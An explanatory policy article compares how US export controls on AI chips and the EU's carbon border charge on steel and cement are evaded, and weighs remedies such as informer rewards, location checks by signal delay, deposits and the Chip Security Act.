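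Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from journalists. Grunewald and Fist counted six news outlets that had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling by June 2025. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings for whole servers that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips. Together, all the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. This figure is unreliable because sellers can invent stock, but Grunewald and Fist didn't need a subpoena to get it. C4ADS also used records that anyone could consult or buy.

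Outsiders have far less evidence of misreported emissions, because mills don't publicize false coal tests. European steelmakers have a strong incentive to watch their competitors, and the CBAM regulation lets affected companies and environmental groups notify the Commission of circumvention. They can spot an odd trade pattern or a suspiciously low price, but the people who know about a false coal test work at the mill or the laboratory and gain nothing by reporting it.

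Rewarding informers could change that. Grunewald and Fist recommend that Congress copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Senators introduced a bill for a similar export-control programme in April 2025. Peters says the maximum fine for an export violation is twice the value of the deal or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For $510 million worth of servers, that would be $1.02 billion, so at the SEC's rates an informer could in theory earn $102 million to $306 million.

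An informer gets a share only of what the government collects, so a reward would strongly tempt an employee of a large server maker but would tempt the bookkeeper of a shell company with an empty bank account much less. Grunewald and Fist also suggest letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, which has the same limitation.

The sums would be smaller under CBAM but could still matter. Suppose a mill understates its emissions by half a tonne per tonne of steel on a 20,000-tonne shipload. The importer would surrender 10,000 too few certificates and face a penalty of €1 million. At the American percentages, an informer would receive €100,000–300,000, many years' pay for a laboratory technician in most exporting countries. EU law protects many whistleblowers inside the EU from retaliation, but it doesn't give them a share of the penalties,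 and it can't protect a technician in India from being sacked.

### Are chips easier to police than steel?

Advanced AI chips should, in principle, be easier to track than steel. A handful of companies design them and TSMC makes most of them, while steel comes from many mills around the world. Each chip has a serial number and costs tens of thousands of dollars. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 22 million H100s, and a database with one line for each would fit on a laptop. Large numbers of chips also need a data centre with a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide.

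The record so far is much less encouraging. The servers in the Supermicro case allegedly evaded export controls even though their manufacturer had compliance staff and BIS had an officer it could send. Estimates of the share of smuggling that investigators detect range from 10% to 80%, which is more uncertainty than anyone would accept about the tonnage of steel passing through Rotterdam.

One reason is that the supply is concentrated only at the top, and Nvidia often can't tell who owns a chip after two or three resales. Having few suppliers also doesn't help much if the largest one sees no problem. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed reports of diversion as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026).

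The chips' high price also helps smugglers. Hiding half a tonne of emissions per tonne of cargo on that 20,000-tonne ship saves about €823,000. A broker's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million comes to $400,000 per eight-chip server, compared with $227,000 in the failed Thai order. These prices come from different deals, so the $173,000 margin is only rough, but at that margin five or six servers would earn as much as the fraud on the whole ship saves. Smugglers can therefore afford front companies, warehouses and replicas. Grunewald and Fist estimated the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million, more than double what BIS then spent on enforcement in a year.

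Jack Burnham, a China analyst who wrote the CyberScoop article, wants to move enforcement from airports to factories, with stricter checks on customers before chips reach a border. The factory is the one point where only a few companies handle the trade. Checks there would also cover sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States, which current export rules don't restrict. But they can only identify the first customer, and in the Supermicro case a co-founder of the manufacturer allegedly helped to find that customer.

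The small number of chips and makers would be an advantage if somebody tracked each chip after its first sale. BIS doesn't have the staff to do this alone, so it would need companies to be willing to share their records. But according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department has been putting more emphasis on enforcement while engaging less with industry.

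## What would close each workaround, and what would take its place?

In Europe, an importer that can't prove its steel's emissions has to pay a CBAM charge based on a default value. But if a data-centre company can't show where its AI chips are, it usually faces no penalty unless the US government proves that they went somewhere forbidden, and the missing evidence can leave the government unable to do so.

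The American burden is lighter in some cases. BIS can fine a company for exporting without a required licence even if the company didn't know it needed one. But in a typical diversion case the first sale looks lawful. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does after that sale unless they had "knowledge" of its plans. The reseller is liable wherever it is, but the records that would prove its liability are usually abroad.

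### Making owners account for their chips

A licence requirement moves part of the burden to the trader, who must tell BIS who will get the chips before they can leave. The requirement has applied to most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries since November 2026. It makes prosecution easier, because a false statement on an application is itself an offence. But it might not have stopped the shipments in the Supermicro case, because Company-1 had a plausible order and BIS would have had to judge it from much the same papers that Supermicro saw.

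BIS could impose obligations on chip owners that continue after delivery. It already requires data centres in its pre-approval programme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Grunewald and Fist propose that all owners notify BIS of every resale, which would extend such records beyond those data centres. If a chip then turned up in Shenzhen, the last recorded owner would have to explain how it got there. But a smuggler could report a sale to a shell company in Jakarta and then close the shell, so BIS would also have to check that chips are at their recorded locations.

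One way to check is to ask owners to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. Suppose a company has secretly sold 30% of its 10,000 chips, and BIS names ten serial numbers. The chance that the company still has all ten is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$$

If only 5% of the chips are gone, the chance of catching the company falls to 60%, and BIS would have to name about 70 chips to be as sure of catching it. Replicas wouldn't help the company, because a laboratory would switch on whatever it received. The drawback is that an honest operator has to take working chips out of its servers.

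Prosecutors would still need to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict anyone of smuggling, but BIS can refuse the next licence without a conviction. Congress could also make it an offence to lose track of a controlled chip. That offence would be the closest equivalent to the default values in carbon border charges, and like them it would penalise honest companies with poor records.

The chip rules already reverse the burden of proof in one case. Chip factories such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor from a designer without US approval is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise, for instance with a confirmed count of fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The presumption works because the factory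 has the chip and can count its transistors, but nobody can measure at the time of sale where a finished chip will be next year.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Owners could account for a chip much more easily if it could prove its location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. It finds satellite navigation unsuitable because the signals often don't get through a data centre's walls and equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

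A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can't be further away than

$$d_{\max} = 200 \text{ km/ms} \times \frac{t}{2}$$

where $t$ is the time for the round trip in milliseconds (ms).

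IAPS worked this out with measured delays between real data centres, using a landmark in Osaka and a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo. A signal from Osaka to Tokyo takes 4.665 ms each way, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If a smuggler has moved the chip to Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 ms each way and the limit rises to 4,848 km. Much of China lies within that distance, so the test no longer rules out China and the owner would have to explain the delay.

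The true distance from Osaka to Shanghai is only about 1,360 km. Cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay, so the method gives only a maximum distance, not a position. A fast answer proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may just mean that an honest owner has a bad connection. An owner in Shanghai can add delay, but that only makes the chip look further from Osaka.

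How well this works depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 19 ms can't be in China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark in under 2 ms to show that it isn't on the mainland. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its answer adds 100 km to its possible distance from the landmark.

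### Ways to fool the check

A smuggler could use a faster connection, such as a radio or laser link, which can carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. To guard against this, officials would have to use the higher speed in the formula, which would raise the Tokyo chip's limit from 933 to about 1,400 km. A circle of that radius just reaches Shanghai, so the Osaka landmark would no longer be enough and Tokyo would need its own.

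Stealing the key would be more useful to a smuggler, because a cheap device in Johor could then answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia's key sits on the chip itself and is difficult to remove. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel think someone with physical access to the chip might still extract it. They propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences instead, and recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Hackers could also attack the landmarks, and IAPS cites earlier research which found that an attacker who controls a third of them can shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 km.

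The simplest trick is to disconnect the chip. A chip that is switched off or still in its box can't respond either, so silence may mean smuggling or a delayed building project, the same uncertainty as with Megaspeed's missing chips. A rule could treat long silence as a failure to account for the chip. Without such a rule, the owner of a smuggled chip would never connect it to a landmark.

Even a clear result is only a reason to investigate. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that such systems only report whether a chip is in its permitted region and leave enforcement to others. It proposes extra hardware that could act against the chip directly. That would be a much stronger sanction than a letter from BIS, which has no effect if the company no longer exists, but a software fault or a hacker could then shut down an honest customer's data centre.

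Location checks would work well against the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case. A replica server has no working chip to sign a response, and BIS might have noticed the missing servers within days instead of sending an officer months later. The checks would do nothing about a Chinese tenant who uses chips in Malaysia over a network, or a shell company that keeps its chips where it said it would. They would also miss chips already in China, because the owners have no reason to install an update that reports them.

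### What it would cost, and why Nvidia objects

IAPS estimated that a system able to rule out restricted countries would need a few dozen landmarks at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS a later estimate of 100–500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The upper figure would buy 55 of the AI servers in the failed Thai order. These sums don't include investigators to follow up the alarms, who would probably cost more than the landmarks.

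The chip industry's main public objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who has a background in physics and co-sponsored the bill to require tracking, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it.

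Other evidence supports Foster's account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, notes that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes run on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The claim that location checks are infeasible therefore looks weak for a basic check, but it is stronger for one that must withstand a Chinese state laboratory with physical access to the chip, because nobody has demonstrated such a check.

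Nvidia also worries about losing customers' trust. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, Nvidia said that the chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that both were a bad idea. Supporters of delay checks reply that the checks need neither, because they reveal only a rough distance and nothing about the customer's data. That is true of the method, but a foreign customer may not be able to confirm that an American-mandated update does nothing else. Some customers might turn to Huawei, although its chips are worse and scarcer.

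However, buyers in Malaysia now need a licence whether or not their chips can report a location. If a reliable location check led BIS to approve their orders faster, many of them might prefer a tracked chip now to an untracked one after months of waiting.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill dating from May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That would make it riskier for a seller to say nothing about a suspicious customer.

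The committee's text is weaker than the phrase "location verification" suggests. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department could choose delay checks, but it could also choose inspections or companies' own statements about where their chips are. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a company might know when to expect them and prepare, as the brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly did. If Commerce settled for company statements, BIS would learn little that isn't already in export papers.

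The Senate is considering whether to include the bill in its version of the yearly defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of stricter chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass three chip measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar the sale of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, so the administration couldn't license them as it did the H200. The Chip Security Act was not law as of 5 December 2026.

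### When cheating pays

A workaround pays as long as

$$G > p \times L$$

where $G$ is the gain if it succeeds, $p$ is the chance of getting caught and $L$ is everything the cheat loses if caught, including the gain if that is lost too. The break-even chance is therefore $G/L$. Below it, cheating pays on average.

An importer who leaves out half a tonne of CO2 saves €41 if undetected. If caught, the importer loses that saving and pays a €50 penalty. For chips, suppose a smuggler buys a server for $227,000, the price in the Thai order, and resells it in China for 1.5 to 2 times as much. Comparing the two deals in the previous section gives a ratio of about 1.8. The maximum fine is twice the value of the deal, or $454,000. These figures leave out the smuggler's other costs.

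| Case | Gain | Loss if caught | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, half a tonne of CO2 left out | €41 | €91 | 45% |
| Server at 1.5 times the price, seized on the way | $113,500 | $340,500 | 33% |
| Server at 1.5 times the price, seized, with the full fine | $113,500 | $794,500 | 14% |
| Server at 1.5 times the price, fined after delivery | $113,500 | $454,000 | 25% |
| Server at twice the price, seized on the way | $227,000 | $454,000 | 50% |
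| Server at twice the price, seized, with the full fine | $227,000 | $908,000 | 25% |
| Server at twice the price, fined after delivery | $227,000 | $454,000 | 50% |

In theory, the American fines deter better than the European ones because a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter in most of these cases. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, as Epoch AI guesses, and every smuggler caught paid the full fine, a typical deal would be a gamble at best.

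Many shell companies would not pay their fines. If BIS collected only one fine in five from them, the expected fine would be $90,800 even if investigators discovered every shipment after delivery. That is less than the $113,500 gain at the lower resale price, so smuggling would still be profitable.

The threat of prison makes smuggling riskier for people whom American police can arrest, such as Hsu in Texas. It does much less to deter a broker who stays in Shenzhen, and the Chinese company that ends up with the server risks neither its money nor its freedom as long as it has no business in the United States. Enforcement affects that buyer only by raising the price. If officials seized 10% of shipments, a smuggler would have to charge $252,000 a server to break even, before other costs. If they seized 30%, the price would have to be $324,000. Some buyers would then give up, but one that can't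 get the chips any other way may pay it.

A deposit would work better than a fine against companies that plan to disappear. The buyer could pay it before delivery and get it back in stages, as long as the chips' location could still be verified. To remove the gain at the higher resale price, the deposit would have to roughly equal the server's price. An honest operator borrowing at 8% would then pay about $18,000 a year in interest for each server, which is a heavy cost. The financial guarantees that importers may have to provide under CBAM work the same way, but can be far smaller because the charge is only a fraction of the steel's price.

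The European penalty doesn't rise with the carbon price. If certificates cost €150, the penalty would have to rise from €100 to about €182 to keep the break-even chance of detection at 45%. Raising the actual chance of detection would also help. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), but it still needed House approval.

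### Which route grows when another closes

A trader who can no longer use one workaround may stop, or may switch to the next cheapest. These are the most likely switches:

| Workaround | What would do most to close it | Where traders would probably turn |
|---|---|---|
| Resource shuffling | A charge based on each country's average emissions | Suppliers in countries with a lower average |
| Rerouting | Proof of where the metal was melted | Products that the charge doesn't cover, or other markets |
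| Misreported emissions | Surprise measurements and verifiers the plant doesn't choose | Resource shuffling, which needs no false figure |
| Smuggling | Location checks, with a penalty for silence | Rented chips and Chinese-made ones |
| Shell companies | Licences for all buyers in a country, with ownership checks | Fronts in countries where buyers need no licence |
| Rented computing power | A limit on what Chinese tenants may use in total | Smuggling, or distillation to save on training |
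| Distillation | Identity checks and information-sharing among providers | Open-weight models and less careful providers |

Several of these switches followed changes to the chip rules. Nvidia answered the 2022 limit on link speeds with the H800, and Megaspeed changed hands three weeks after the October 2023 rules. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies moved more of their training to South-East Asia, and smugglers reportedly brought over $1 billion worth of chips into China in about three months.

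The timing fits displacement but doesn't prove it. Chinese demand for computing power was growing anyway, and Nvidia's new Blackwell servers, which smugglers also wanted, became widely available in those months. Opening a legal route should have the reverse effect, but too few licensed H200s have reached China to test this.

The November limit on renting is a bigger test. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are far too many to split into contracts below the limit. Smuggling that many chips instead would add about 13% to the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in 2025. The smuggling networks might manage that, and Washington would be worse off for each chip that moved from a rented rack in Johor to a warehouse in Shenzhen, because no rental company could switch it off there.

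But replacements are rarely as good as what they replace. Moonshot expects delays to its models without foreign computing power, which suggests that smuggled and Chinese-made chips cannot easily replace rented ones.

Smugglers can also change countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) prepares for this by letting the Commerce Secretary add any country to the five where buyers need a licence. Adding a country this way could be faster than the EU's pursuit of Chinese glass-fibre mesh from one Asian country to the next. India, through which C4ADS traced some shipments of restricted chips, is not among the five.

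A Chinese company can also have chips made under another company's name. In 2024 researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The presumption factories must now apply to unknown designers is a response to this route. McGuire notes that the November rule restored restrictions of this kind, which the Biden administration had introduced but the government had not fully enforced.

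### Chip laws in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Officials in the countries along the route can search places that American officers can't, but they need a domestic law to act on. Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. It introduced the permit about ten days after press reports that Washington was considering restricting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

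The exporter must get the permit before the chips leave. When Malaysian customs officers find undeclared AI servers at an airport, as they did in June 2026, they no longer have to enforce a foreign rule. If the exporter has no permit, they don't have to prove that the chips were going to China. But the permit only covers chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, so it doesn't stop a data centre in Johor from renting chips to a Chinese tenant.

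Singapore has relied on its fraud law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. A false answer on a supplier's end-use form can therefore lead to a prison sentence in Singapore, whatever American law requires. But the charge requires a victim who was deceived, so it doesn't fit if the supplier is in on the scheme or never asks who will use the equipment. Singapore has said it isn't legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its first response to the November rule was to study the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

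Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to send them strategic technology. This matters more than a similar listing by another country would, because TSMC is Taiwanese. But like the American Entity List, Taiwan's list misses newly founded front companies.

If Malaysia inspects more shipments, a smuggler may send the next one through Thailand or Indonesia. The United States has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, partly to make neighbours tighten their rules together. Each country still has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its neighbours, because data centres bring investment and most of their customers are legitimate.

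### Steel and cement after the gaps close

When importers lost the general right to use default values in 2024, during CBAM's trial period, many more of them supplied figures from real plants. That moved the risk from overly generous defaults to unverified plant data.

The planned extension to 417 products would push the same problem further down the supply chain. Once steel brackets are on the list, a Turkish factory that sells them gains nothing from pressing them abroad, but it might start selling a finished machine part that isn't listed. Moving production pays less as products become more complex, so this displacement is easier to contain than chip smuggling, where a new route through another country costs little more than the old one.

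Cement will provide a better test. If CBAM caused the increase in non-European cement shipped to Britain in 2026, that cement's share of British imports should fall after Britain introduces its own charge on 1 January 2027. The fall may be modest if the British rates are as low as the industry fears. Some of that cement could return to the EU, where importers would pay the charge, but operators of high-emission plants have reason to ship to countries without one instead.
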